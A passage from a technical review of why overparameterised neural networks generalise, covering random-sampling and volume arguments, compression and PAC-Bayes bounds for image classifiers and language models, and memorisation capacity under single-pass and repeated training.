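4. By the union bound, the chance that any such function on the list fits the training set is at most about $Me^{-\varepsilon n}$.

The list's length varies slightly with the training set, which adds a small term. The final result is that the error is below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

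$$n>\frac{\ln(1/p)+3\ln(2/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

If $p$ is one in a million, 249 examples guarantee an error below 10% with 95% confidence. If $p$ is $10^{-100}$, about 2,400 examples are enough. The number of parameters affects this guarantee only through $p$.

To estimate $p$, Buzaglo and colleagues considered networks whose weights each take one of $Q$ values, including zero. A wide network computes the same function as a narrow teacher if some of its units copy the teacher's and all the others have output weights of zero. For networks with one hidden layer and no bias terms, this gives

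$$\ln\frac1p\le(d_0k^*+k)\ln Q$$

where $d_0$ is the number of inputs, $k^*$ the number of hidden units in the teacher and $k$ the number in the wide network. The other units' input weights do not appear, because they can take any values.

For example, if a teacher with two hidden units could label MNIST's 784-pixel images, about 143,000 examples would guarantee an error below 10% for a network with 1,000 hidden units and 8-bit weights ($Q=256$). A bound that counted all 785,000 of the network's weights would require 44 million examples. The smaller figure is still more than twice the size of the MNIST training set.

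The guarantee depends on the labels, so it avoids the objection from Zhang and colleagues' random-label experiments. Random labels generally need a wide teacher, which makes $p$ tiny and the guarantee vacuous. The weak point is the assumption that a narrow teacher exists for real data. The theorem also applies only to guess and check, so it is relevant to ordinary training with SGD only if the two methods behave alike.

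### The volume hypothesis

In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) proposed the volume hypothesis, which is that among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well occupy much more space than those that generalise badly. On this view, gradient descent finds good networks mainly because there are more of them. They trained networks with several methods that do not use gradients, including guess and check, and reported that these networks generalised about as well as those trained with SGD.

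Guess and check, which samples random weights until a network fits the training data, is practical only on tiny problems. Labels chosen by coin toss match all $n$ two-class examples with probability $2^{-n}$, which is one in 65,536 for 16 examples and one in 4.3 billion for 32. Chiang and colleagues therefore used two classes from MNIST or CIFAR-10, between 2 and 32 training images, and LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 parameters.

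Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison and traced the result to the starting weights. Chiang and colleagues had drawn each weight uniformly between −1 and 1, which gives LeNet very large outputs. Once such a network classifies every training image correctly, its cross-entropy loss and gradient are almost zero. SGD then practically stops while many images are still close to the class boundary. Standard (Kaiming) initialisation avoids this problem by scaling the random weights to the size of each layer. The scale of the weights does not affect guess and check, because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network does not change its predictions.

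With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, Peleg and Hein collected 2,000 fitted networks each from SGD and from guess and check. With the original initialisation, the SGD networks averaged 83.6% test accuracy and the guess and check networks 82.8%. With proper initialisation, SGD reached 96.3%. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guess and check. These networks already fitted every training image, but further training improved the test accuracy of almost all of them, an improvement that only gradient descent can account for.

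The architecture still contributed a great deal. Guessing between two digits is right 50% of the time. Random networks that fit 16 images beat that by 33 percentage points, compared with 46 for well-initialised SGD.

Increasing the width of the networks improved generalisation under SGD but left the accuracy of guess and check roughly constant. Deeper networks did worse under guess and check, and either worse or no better under SGD. Peleg and Hein therefore attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture. They do not claim that depth is harmful in general, since it is known to help when there is more data.

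Chiang and colleagues had reported that width also improves generalisation under guess and check, but they compared networks whose losses were similar after division by a product of layer norms. That product overstates how much the output can change with the input, by an amount that varies with width. When Peleg and Hein instead divided by an estimate of the network's steepest slope, the trend reversed.

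### A case with proofs

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) compares gradient descent with guess and check for matrix factorisation, the recovery of a low-rank matrix from a few measurements. Guess and check draws the factors at random until their product agrees with the measurements to within a fixed tolerance.

Their theorem about width covers linear networks and networks with antisymmetric activations such as tanh. As the width grows, guess and check becomes no better than drawing one random network and ignoring the data. Each entry of a wide random product is a sum of many small random terms, so the entries come to behave like independent normal variables, and the measured part of the matrix gives no information about the rest. Gradient descent from small initial weights provably recovers the matrix in a two-layer linear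 case, however wide the network. Buzaglo and colleagues' result is compatible with this, because their guarantee weakens as the width $k$ grows.

The theorem about depth has the opposite result. For linear networks and a true matrix of rank 1, the probability that guess and check generalises badly shrinks in proportion to one over the depth. Multiplying many random matrices makes one pattern dominate. If each extra matrix doubled the strength of the strongest pattern relative to the next, ten of them would multiply the ratio by about 1,000. Deep random products are therefore nearly rank 1 before any data is used, and the measurements only have to select the right rank-1 matrix.

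Alexander and colleagues confirmed both trends on 5 × 5 matrices with 15 measurements. Depth helps here because the true matrix has the structure that deep products tend to have. Peleg and Hein, however, found that depth hurt on images. The theorems use different distributions of random weights and contain unspecified constants, so they cannot be used to work out how wide or deep a given network must be for either effect to matter.

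### Measuring volume with more data

Guess and check does not work with hundreds of examples, so physicists borrowed methods for estimating how many states of a material have a given energy. They define entropy as the logarithm of the volume of weight space with a given training loss and test performance. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Ge Zhang, 2022) applied these methods to a small network that classifies points on spirals. Among networks with no training errors, those that occupied the most volume had very high test accuracy.

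In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (2025, published in a journal in 2026), Yang, Zhang and colleagues extended the method to several tasks with training sets of 40 to 2,500 examples. They estimated the volume by simulating the weights as moving particles. In many cases, the typical network with a low training loss generalised at least as well as one trained by SGD. The advantage was larger in narrow networks and faded at a width of 1,000, which is the same direction as Alexander and colleagues' theorem about width.

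Pakman and colleagues noticed that the experiments against the volume hypothesis had used at most 32 examples, while those in its favour had used more. They therefore tested training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with all ten classes. Each weight in their networks was either −1 or 1, so volume became a count of weight settings. The smallest network had 75,958 weights.

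They estimated $g(A,Q)$, the number of settings with training accuracy $A$ and test accuracy $Q$, with the Wang–Landau algorithm. It starts by treating all values of $g$ as equal and repeats the following steps:

1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and calculate the new accuracies $A'$ and $Q'$.
2. Accept the change with probability $\min\{1,\,g(A,Q)/g(A',Q')\}$, using the current estimates. A move from a state with an estimate of 1,000 to one with 10 always goes ahead, and the reverse move goes ahead one time in 100.
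3. Multiply the estimate for the resulting state by a factor $f>1$, which discourages further visits.
4. When the visits are spread almost evenly over all the states, replace $f$ by its square root and start counting visits again.

Keeping the visits even requires large estimates for common states, so the estimates converge to the true counts, up to a constant factor. Among settings that fit every training image, the counts peaked sharply at one test accuracy, so guess and check would almost always produce that accuracy. The largest run took 645 hours.

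The table compares this accuracy with that of full-batch gradient descent, adapted for binary weights. Each cell gives random sampling first and gradient descent second, in per cent.

| Data | Network | 30 images | 300 images | 600 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Base | 28.5 / 58.7 | 66.6 / 83.2 | 75.0 / 88.5 |
| MNIST | Deeper | 29.5 / 55.2 | 70.5 / 78.8 | 72.9 / 85.5 |
| MNIST | Wider | 30.9 / 59.5 | 68.7 / 84.1 | 77.1 / 89.0 |
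| Fashion-MNIST | Base | 31.7 / 58.8 | 62.1 / 76.5 | 67.3 / 76.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Deeper | 32.4 / 53.6 | 61.5 / 72.8 | 65.6 / 71.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Wider | 33.4 / 61.2 | 62.0 / 77.5 | 68.1 / 79.6 |

For the base network on MNIST, the advantage of gradient descent fell from 30.2 points with 30 images to 13.5 with 600. The advantage was smaller with 600 images than with 30 in every row, although it rose from 8.3 to 12.6 points between 300 and 600 images for the deeper network on MNIST. Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture's bias dominates as the training set grows.

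This only partly reconciles the earlier results. Gradient descent was still ahead by 5 to 14 points with 600 images, whereas Yang and colleagues often found no advantage for SGD at all. The gap also shrinks partly because both methods improve. For the base network on MNIST, random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. The networks were small, and real ones have continuous weights, so the trend might not continue at ordinary scale.

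The study also compared full-batch training with mini-batch training. Full-batch training had higher average accuracy in 16 of the 18 cases, which is further evidence that good generalisation does not depend on the noise in SGD.

Pakman and colleagues also object to volume as a basic explanation, calling it "either tautological or ill-defined". Whether a weight setting generalises well depends on the true labels of new examples, so the volume of good settings depends on more than the network and training set. They consider it more fundamental that networks with random weights tend to compute simple functions. Good solutions then occupy a large volume whenever the true rule is simple in the way the architecture favours.

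### Volume around larger networks

Random sampling is not a practical way to find a trained language model. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated the chance that random initial weights would give almost the same predictions as Pythia 31M, a small trained language model, at about one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$. Like Fan and colleagues, they measured distances in random directions, stopping where the predictions changed noticeably.

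Scherlis and Belrose used the same method to compare two image classifiers with 3.4 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10. For one classifier, they added a term to the loss that rewarded bad predictions on a separate set of images. Both reached a low training loss, but the network trained with the added term generalised worse and ended in a smaller region. This agrees with the volume hypothesis, although Fan and colleagues found the opposite order when they compared networks trained on different amounts of data. Scherlis and Belrose say it is unclear how close their estimates are to the true volumes, and naive versions of the method can underestimate the volumes by millions of orders of magnitude.

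## 2017 to 2026: guarantees from how far a trained network can be compressed

Guess and check generalises well when random weights have a reasonable chance of producing the right function, however many other functions the network can compute. A similar guarantee covers networks trained by gradient descent or any other method. It requires assigning a probability to every possible network before seeing the data, and it is strong if the trained network has a high probability. In practice, the networks with high probability are usually those that compress to a small file.

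### A separate allowance for each function

The parameter-counting bound gives every function in the class an equal share of the permitted failure probability $\delta$. The shares can also be unequal. Suppose that the class is countable, meaning that a list (possibly infinite) can include every function in it. Give each function $h$ a positive weight $P(h)$, fixed before anyone sees the data, so that all the weights add up to at most 1. These weights are the prior. The proof that Wilson gives has three steps:

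1. For one function chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality says that the population risk exceeds the training loss by $t$ or more with probability at most $e^{-2nt^2}$.
2. Choose a different $t$ for each function, so that this probability equals $\delta P(h)$.
3. By the union bound, the probability that any function exceeds its own limit is at most the sum of all the $\delta P(h)$, which is at most $\delta$.

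Solving step 2 for $t$ gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for every $h$ in the class,

$$L_D(h)\le L_{\text{train}}(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}+\ln\frac1\delta}{2n}}$$

The training method does not appear in the formula, so $h$ can be whatever function SGD produced. If $P$ gives equal weight to each of the $M$ functions in a class, $\ln(1/P(h))$ is $\ln M$, which gives the parameter-counting bound. If the weights are unequal, the bound is smaller for functions with weight more than $1/M$.

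One way to set the shares is by description length. If no description is the beginning of another, the sum of $2^{-\text{length}}$ over all descriptions is at most 1, so a function with a description of $K$ bits can have a share of $2^{-K}$. The length of the shortest program that produces a function is its Kolmogorov complexity. No algorithm can compute this in general, but any file that stores the network gives an upper limit. For a file of $C$ bits, $\ln(1/P(h))$ is at most $C\ln 2+2\ln C$, where the second term accounts for marking the end of the file. The architecture and the program that unpacks the file add nothing to this limit if they are fixed without looking at the training data.

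### A classifier in 4 kilobytes

Suppose that someone trains a classifier on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and compresses it to 4 kilobytes, or 32,768 bits. With $\delta=0.05$, the guaranteed gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{32{,}768\ln 2+2\ln 32{,}768+\ln 20}{2\times 50{,}000}}=\sqrt{\frac{22{,}713+21+3}{100{,}000}}\approx 0.48$$

If the compressed classifier still gets every training image right, its error rate on new images is below 48% with 95% confidence. This bound is not vacuous, because guessing among ten categories is wrong 90% of the time. The bound on the gap grows with the square root of the file size. It would be 24 percentage points for a 1-kilobyte file and 95 for a 16-kilobyte file, which is vacuous.

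The same calculation gives a vacuous bound for a network that has memorised random labels. Anyone with the training images could run the network to recover the labels, so a description of the network must be at least as long as the shortest description of the labels. For 50,000 random labels from ten classes, that is about 166,000 bits, or 20 kilobytes, and very few sets of random labels have a much shorter description. The bound on the gap is then about 1.07, which is vacuous because the gap cannot exceed 1. For a network trained on true labels, the bound can be small. A bound based on VC dimension cannot distinguish the two cases.

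### From one network to a distribution over weights

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") extend the argument to a probability distribution $Q$ over networks. Someone chooses the prior $P$ before seeing the data, and training can then produce any $Q$. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, give a standard version for losses between 0 and 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for every $Q$ at once,

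$$\mathbb E_{h\sim Q}[L_D(h)]\le \mathbb E_{h\sim Q}[L_{\text{train}}(h)]+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}},\qquad \mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert P)=\mathbb E_{h\sim Q}\left[\ln\frac{Q(h)}{P(h)}\right]$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert P)$, measures how much $Q$ differs from the prior $P$. If $Q$ puts all its probability on one network $h$, the divergence equals $\ln(1/P(h))$ and the bound is almost the same as the one for a single function. Otherwise the guarantee covers the average error of networks drawn at random from $Q$.

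Flatness enters through the width of $Q$. Suppose that the prior for each weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that $Q$ centres the weight on its trained value $w$ with standard deviation $s$. The weight then adds

$$\ln\frac1s+\frac{s^2+w^2}{2}-\frac12$$

to the divergence. For $w=0.5$, this is 6.5 if the weight tolerates random changes of only about 0.001, and 0.44 if it tolerates changes of about 0.5. Around a flat minimum, $Q$ can be wide without raising the training loss much, so the divergence is smaller. This is a more refined version of the bit count that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber used in 1994.

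A flat minimum alone is not enough for a useful bound. If each of a million weights added 0.44 to the divergence, the total would be 440,000, but guaranteeing a gap of at most one half with 50,000 examples requires a total of no more than about 25,000. Most weights therefore have to stay close to the prior in both position and width. Rescaling the layers of a ReLU network undermines ordinary measures of sharpness but does not invalidate the bound. It usually changes the divergence, so two networks that make identical predictions can have different valid guarantees.

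### From digits to ImageNet

In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained non-vacuous bounds for networks with many more parameters than training examples by searching for a distribution $Q$ that made the PAC-Bayes bound small. Wilson notes that their bound was non-vacuous for networks trained on ordinary MNIST and vacuous for networks trained on noisy MNIST, which is consistent with the argument about memorised labels. Their guarantee applied to networks with weights drawn at random from $Q$, whereas practitioners normally use one fixed network.

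Zhou, Veitch and colleagues extended these guarantees to ImageNet in a 2019 paper. They shortened the description of a network by training fewer parameters and by quantisation, which rounds each weight to one of a few allowed values. If the network loses little accuracy, the bound can use the length of the shorter description.

Lotfi and colleagues went further in 2022 by training a network only within a small random subspace, so that a short list of coordinates determined all of its weights, and then quantising the coordinates. For a network with millions of parameters, they guaranteed a CIFAR-10 error rate of at most 16.6% with at least 95% confidence. With the simple formula and 50,000 images, that guarantee would require compressing the network to a file of about 500 bytes, even if the training error were zero. Researchers usually reach such small sizes by learning the prior from part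 of the training data, which changes what the guarantee means.

### Language models, one token at a time

Language models predict each token of a text from the tokens before it, so their training examples are not independent. In 2024, Lotfi and colleagues addressed this by counting each document as a single example. But according to Finzi and colleagues, modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. A non-vacuous document-level bound therefore required compressing the model more than a hundredfold, which severely degraded its performance.

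Lotfi and colleagues also derived a per-token bound. It bounds the average loss if the next token at each position in the training text were redrawn from the true distribution given the same preceding text. There are far more tokens than documents, so the model needs much less compression.

Finzi and colleagues improved this bound for models trained with the best split of computing power between model size and data. For such models, the number of parameters $N$ is about a twentieth of the number of training tokens $D$. If quantisation leaves $b$ bits per parameter, the complexity per token is approximately

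$$\mathcal C=\frac ND\,b\ln 2$$

With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, their guarantee is

$$R_{\text{final}}\le \hat R+\mathcal C\ln V+\Sigma\sqrt{\mathcal C}+\sqrt{2\mathcal C}+(\hat R_q-\hat R)$$

Here $\hat R$ is the original model's training loss, $\hat R_q$ is its training loss after quantisation, and $R_{\text{final}}$ is its expected loss per token after both quantisation and smoothing. Smoothing mixes the model's predictions with a small amount of uniform guessing, which limits the loss from any one confident mistake.

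Their example uses a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 3 bits per parameter. They round $\mathcal C$ up to 1/9. The loss is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

| Term | Meaning | Size (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal C\ln V$ | Complexity times the loss of random guessing | 11/9 ≈ 1.22 |
| $\Sigma\sqrt{\mathcal C}$ | Variation in the loss between tokens, with $\Sigma\approx 0.1$ | 1/30 ≈ 0.03 |
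| $\sqrt{2\mathcal C}$ | Cost of smoothing | 1.4/3 ≈ 0.47 |
| $\hat R_q-\hat R$ | Extra training loss from quantisation | ≈ 0.10 |
| Total | | ≈ 1.8 |

The training loss in this example is about 2 nats, so the guaranteed loss is about 3.8. Random guessing among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of $\ln 50{,}000$, or about 11. These three losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 14%, 2% and 0.002% for the correct token. The guarantee is therefore far from vacuous, but the gap it allows, about 1.8 nats, is much larger than the gaps measured in large language models.

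The new bound improves on the earlier per-token bound in its first term, which is proportional to $\mathcal C$ instead of $\sqrt{\mathcal C/2}$. With $\mathcal C=1/9$ and losses up to 11, this term falls from 2.6 nats to 1.2. The improvement comes from taking account of how much the loss actually varies, whereas the earlier bound allowed for the worst case at every token.

Finzi and colleagues computed the bound for the Pythia language models, a family with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and public training data. They quantised the weights to 4 bits and left out the largest model because it did not quantise properly. Both the bound and the training loss improved with scale. The loss variation and the quantisation gap shrank as the models grew, but the two largest terms, for complexity and smoothing, did not, because they depend only on the bits per parameter, the number of parameters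 per token and the vocabulary.

The guarantee covers only the smoothed and quantised version of the model, and only the next token after contexts from the training text. It does not directly cover new documents, where the contexts are new as well. It is also still a form of parameter counting. The result is non-vacuous because the models use few bits per parameter and have about twenty training tokens per parameter, so they are not overparameterised in the sense that matters for the bound. The calculation therefore has little bearing on an image classifier with 33 parameters per training example.

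A second argument in the same paper replaces the parameter count with an estimate of how much the model learned. Suppose a sender and a receiver start with identical untrained models. The sender encodes each batch of text using the current model, and both then train on it, so their models stay identical. The total length of the messages is the area under the loss curve. Subtracting the length of the same text encoded with the final model leaves an estimate of the information in the weights. For the Pythia models, this estimate grew roughly as the square root of the number of parameters, so the complexity per token should fall with scale. It was larger than the simple count of quantised bits for the models tested, but the count would overtake it at 20 to 30 billion parameters. The estimate is not a strict guarantee, because it subtracts the final model's code length where a proof would need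 the shortest possible one.

### Guarantees for the original network

Compression bounds apply to the compressed network, which may behave differently from the original. Bazinet and colleagues show that the original network's error rate is at most the compressed network's error rate plus the rate at which the two disagree. This holds because whenever the original is wrong about an image, either the compressed network is wrong too or the two disagree. Measuring disagreement requires new images but no labels.

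The tests used a small convolutional network for MNIST and a ResNet18 for CIFAR-10, at 99% confidence. The table gives error rates in per cent.

| Data | Stand-in for the original | Stand-in: test error | Stand-in: bound | Original: test error | Original: bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Compressed network | 0.89 | 2.45 | 0.50 | 3.45 |
| MNIST | PAC-Bayes network | 0.82 | 2.28 | 0.50 | 4.83 |
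| CIFAR-10 | Compressed network | 14.95 | 20.15 | 5.84 | 35.06 |
| CIFAR-10 | PAC-Bayes network | 11.33 | 14.04 | 5.84 | 28.13 |

A bound based on weight norms, computed for the same ResNet18, came to about $4\times10^{21}$ per cent. The new bounds are far tighter, but mostly because they use held-out data. Each stand-in in the table began as an ordinary network trained on part of the training set, 50% of it for the compressed CIFAR-10 network. This pretrained network served as the prior, and the bound used only the remaining examples. Describing the update to the prior then took about 30 bytes. Bazinet and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10 the best bounds came from updates that barely improved on the pretrained network, if at all. The learning had already happened in pretraining, so the bound in effect tested the pretrained network on data it had not seen.

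Their tightest results, 1.79% on MNIST and 17.36% on CIFAR-10, came from stand-ins trained on a random part of the data and tested on the rest. These guarantees are useful when labels are scarce. With the 10,000 labelled CIFAR-10 test images, the sampling error is less than a percentage point, so testing the original network directly gives a much tighter estimate of its error and needs no theory of why it generalises.

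Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, claim a guarantee for 30 unmodified ImageNet networks using only the training data. They divide the space of images into 200 regions and add to the training error a term that depends on how the training images are spread over these regions. With randomly placed regions, this term is 36.65 points for all 30 networks because it does not depend on the network.

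The theorem cannot be right as stated. A lookup table that stores all 1.28 million training images with their labels, and gives the same answer to every other image, has a training error of 0. The theorem would therefore guarantee an error below 37%, but the table misclassifies about 99.9% of new images. The proof appears to go wrong where it treats the trained network as fixed while the training data vary. Bazinet and colleagues also computed this bound, using held-out data to place the regions, and got 90.58% for CIFAR-10, which is no better than the 90% error of random guessing.

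Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, describe the internal activity of a frozen language model with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Their bound grows with the number of features that the data activate, and becomes non-vacuous with about 50,000 evaluation samples. They concede that a plain Hoeffding bound on the frozen model would be tighter, but defend theirs as a source of insight into the model's structure. Because the model was fixed before the evaluation data arrived, its generalisation guarantee on those data needs no measure of complexity. The bound therefore does not show that sparse features cause the model to generalise.

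### Fine-tuning with checkable rewards

Compression gives better guarantees when most of the learning happened on other data. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, apply compression to a common way of improving language models, in which a program checks the model's answers and rewards correct ones. The pretrained model is fixed beforehand, so the bound only has to account for the update to its weights.

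A language model's answers are random, which complicates the proof. A mathematical device called the Gumbel-max trick draws all the random numbers in advance, without reference to the model. The answer then depends on the prompt, the random numbers and the weights in a fixed way, and the countable-class argument applies. If an update takes $C$ bits to store, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, then with $m$ training prompts and $k$ answers to each, the average reward on new prompts is at least the average on the training prompts minus

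$$\left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt k}\right)\sqrt{\frac{C\ln2+2\ln C+\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

For example, with 10,000 prompts, 100 answers to each and $\delta=0.05$, an update stored in 20 bytes lowers the guaranteed accuracy by about 9 points.

Because the bound depends on the final update, not on how it was found, Zhu and colleagues first trained a large "teacher" update by reinforcement learning. They then trained a tiny update to imitate the teacher and quantised the result. The tiny updates kept 84% to 97% of the teachers' accuracy and were on average 14,796 times more compressible. Across mathematics, programming, general-knowledge reasoning and translating questions into database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 9% to 51% above that of the original model and within 6% to 11% of the fine-tuned model's measured accuracy. These are the first non-vacuous bounds for this kind of training in models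 with billions of parameters. They cover only the fine-tuning step, not what the model learned in pretraining.

### Whether compressibility explains the small gap

Wilson argues that these bounds, together with soft inductive biases, resolve the puzzle of overparameterised networks. A soft inductive bias favours some solutions over others that fit equally well, without ruling any out. A convolutional network, by contrast, has a hard restriction, because each filter must use the same weights everywhere in the image. A fully connected network with a penalty for departing from that pattern would have a soft bias instead.

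Wilson's example compares three polynomials on three small regression problems: one of degree 2, one of degree 15, and one of degree 15 with a penalty that increases with the power of each term. The penalised polynomial did at least as well as the other two on every problem and at every training set size. In the countable-class bound, the prior expresses a similar preference. It gives every function some weight, so the model can fit anything, but the bound guarantees a small gap for a function with a large weight. Wilson adds that larger networks often compress into smaller files after training than small networks do, so the bound can tighten as the number of parameters grows. This would also account for the second descent in test error.

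Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that this account has an explanatory gap. Classical theory bounds the generalisation gap for a small class of functions, but they know of no theorem that gives a similar bound from the simplicity of an individual network. They discuss compression bounds as a possible exception. These bounds are tight only if the networks that fit the data are compressible under the chosen prior, so in their view the link to generalisation depends on an assumption about the learning problem.

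The derivation supports part of each position. It gives a guarantee for each individual function, assuming only that the examples are independent and the prior is fixed in advance. It does not assume that the world is simple. If the bound computed for a trained network is small, the gap is small with the stated confidence, whatever the reason.

The proof does not depend on simplicity, though. Suppose we fix a network with 50 million randomly chosen bits in its weights before seeing any data, and give it a prior probability of one half. If that network fits 50,000 training images, the bound guarantees a gap below 0.61 percentage points (with $\delta=0.05$), although its weights have no short description in any ordinary language. The bound is tighter for functions with higher prior probability, and favouring functions with short descriptions is only one way to assign that probability. Sterkenburg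 and colleagues similarly observe that a small class made entirely of complicated functions has the same classical guarantee as an equally small class of simple ones.

Description length also depends on the language in which the description is written. Wilson argues that switching languages changes it by at most the length of a translation program, typically a few kilobytes, which is negligible beside datasets of terabytes. This argument works for large language models but not for CIFAR-10, where 4 kilobytes are enough to raise the bound on the generalisation gap from almost nothing to 0.48. For datasets of that size, the choice of language can determine whether the bound is vacuous.

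The person who computes the bound chooses the prior, and the training method need not use it. A poor choice makes the bound loose but not false. Trying several priors loosens the bound only slightly if they are listed in advance. In the 4-kilobyte example, taking the best of 1,000 adds only $\ln 1{,}000\approx 7$ to a total of about 22,700. The bound may not hold if the prior is chosen after looking at the data used to compute it. Researchers have refined architectures and compression methods on CIFAR-10 for years, so these are not strictly independent of its training images, and no term in the formula corrects for this.

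These bounds can guarantee that a particular network has a limited gap, and they attribute this to a measurable property, how far the network can be compressed. They don't explain why gradient descent on real data produces such compressible networks. Finzi and colleagues say the same of their own result, which gives evidence that language models have low complexity but doesn't explain why. Wilson suggests that neural networks and natural data both favour short descriptions.

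Sterkenburg and colleagues think that is the assumption that needs an argument, and they consider three ways to make one. The first is that the world itself is simple, which they find too general to explain much. The second is that people collect and organise data in ways that leave simple patterns in it. The third is to drop the search for a universal principle and study the structure of each kind of data separately. They cite Batterman and Woodward (2025), who argue that real photographs have specific statistical regularities, including power-law correlations, and that deep networks are well suited to finding them.

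## 2020 to 2026: language and diffusion models that stop before memorising

Compression bounds do not explain why training on real data produces networks that compress well. For the largest models, part of the answer may be that training stops before they have memorised much. Developers usually train a language model on each piece of text about once. Image generators train on the same images many times, but they take much longer to memorise them than to learn to produce good new ones.

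### One pass over the data

A training program computes the loss on each batch before it updates the weights. Let $\theta_t$ be the weights before step $t$ and $B_t$ the batch for that step. If training never reuses an example, $\theta_t$ depends only on earlier batches, so the examples in $B_t$ are as new to the network as a test set would be:

$$\mathbb{E}[L_{B_t}(\theta_t)]=\mathbb{E}[L_D(\theta_t)]$$

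As long as training does not revisit data, the logged training loss is an unbiased estimate of the current network's test loss. Montanari and Urbani (2025) note in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks* that, under weak assumptions, the generalisation gap vanishes during this period.

The final network can still have a gap that the log does not show. Suppose a model predicts each number in a sequence as the average of the numbers before it, and the numbers have variance 1. After 99 numbers, its expected squared error is 1.01 on the 100th and on any other new number. After it learns from the 100th, its expected squared error is 0.99 on the 100 numbers it has seen and still 1.01 on new ones. Measuring this gap of 0.02 requires running the final model on its training data again.

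The 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, compared training and validation loss. The gap between them grew only minimally with model size and training time. GPT-3's developers concluded that most of the gap arose because one set of text was harder than the other, not because of overfitting.

### Duplicates and leaked test text

The argument about single-pass training assumes that every batch is new. Web pages often contain the same text, so a single pass can include the same passage many times. The logged loss on the later copies is lower than it would be on new text.

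Text that appears in both the training and validation sets makes the measured generalisation gap too small. If a model has a loss of 2 nats per token on new text and 0.1 on memorised passages, and it has memorised 5% of the validation text, its measured validation loss is 1.905, which is 0.095 below its loss on new text. Leaked benchmark questions similarly inflate accuracy. A model that answers 70% of new questions correctly scores 73% if it has memorised the answers to a tenth of the benchmark.

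Developers try to remove overlaps between training and test data before training, but filters miss some. GPT-3's developers removed duplicates from their validation text, but a bug left some benchmark text in the training data. They scored the model again on the questions without any detected overlap, and most results hardly changed.

### Whether language models are overparameterised

Whether a language model is overparameterised depends on whether its parameters are compared with training tokens or documents, since Finzi and colleagues count about 20 tokens per parameter but far fewer documents than parameters. A more direct test of whether a model can memorise its training set is to compare the information it can store with the information in the data.

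Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much small transformers memorise by training them on sequences of random tokens. Such sequences contain no pattern to learn, and their information content is known exactly. The number of bits memorised is this content minus the length of the same data after compression with the trained model. The total rose with dataset size until it levelled off at the model's capacity. Across 16 model sizes, the average capacity was 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights, so doubling the precision added only 9%.

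Other measurements give lower values. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter, based on synthetic facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the random-data method and found 0.78 bits per parameter for a different family of transformers. The capacity depends on the network and how it was trained, but a rough figure is enough to distinguish image classifiers from language models.

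The small Inception network that Zhang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 has 1.65 million parameters. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store 5.9 million bits, about 36 times the 166,000 bits in a full set of random labels. At 0.78 bits per parameter, it could store the labels more than seven times over. Morris and colleagues' example of a modern language model has 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its capacity would be about 29 billion bits. At a typical loss of 2 nats (2.9 bits) per token, the training text contains about 43 trillion bits that the model cannot predict, roughly 1,500 times its capacity.

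A language model like this cannot fit its training set exactly. Even at 20 tokens per parameter, its total capacity is only 0.18 bits (0.12 nats) per token, so memorising specific passages could lower the average training loss by only about 6%. The model could still memorise some passages completely, particularly those that appear many times in the training set.

For ordinary text, Morris and colleagues had to separate memorised passages from general knowledge. A model that can state the value of $2^{100}$ may have memorised a training example or may have learned arithmetic. They therefore counted only information that a larger reference model, trained on much more text, did not have. Small training sets filled the models' capacity with details of particular passages. Once the data exceeded that capacity, the models memorised particular passages less and learned more general patterns. The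 test-loss peak of double descent also began at this point. Morris and colleagues predict that most modern language models are trained on so much data that nobody can reliably tell whether an average passage was in it.

### Repeating the data

Repeating training text makes memorisation easier. Developers may have to reuse text when they run out of new material, which already happens in languages with little writing online. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters. In some experiments they fixed the amount of computation and varied how much of the text was new, and in others they fixed the text and varied model size and the number of passes through it.

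A few repeats cost very little. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that made four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a validation loss only 0.5% higher than one that made a single pass over 178 billion. To describe the declining value of repeats, they fitted a formula for the equivalent amount of new text:

$$D'=U+U\,R^*\left(1-e^{-R/R^*}\right)$$

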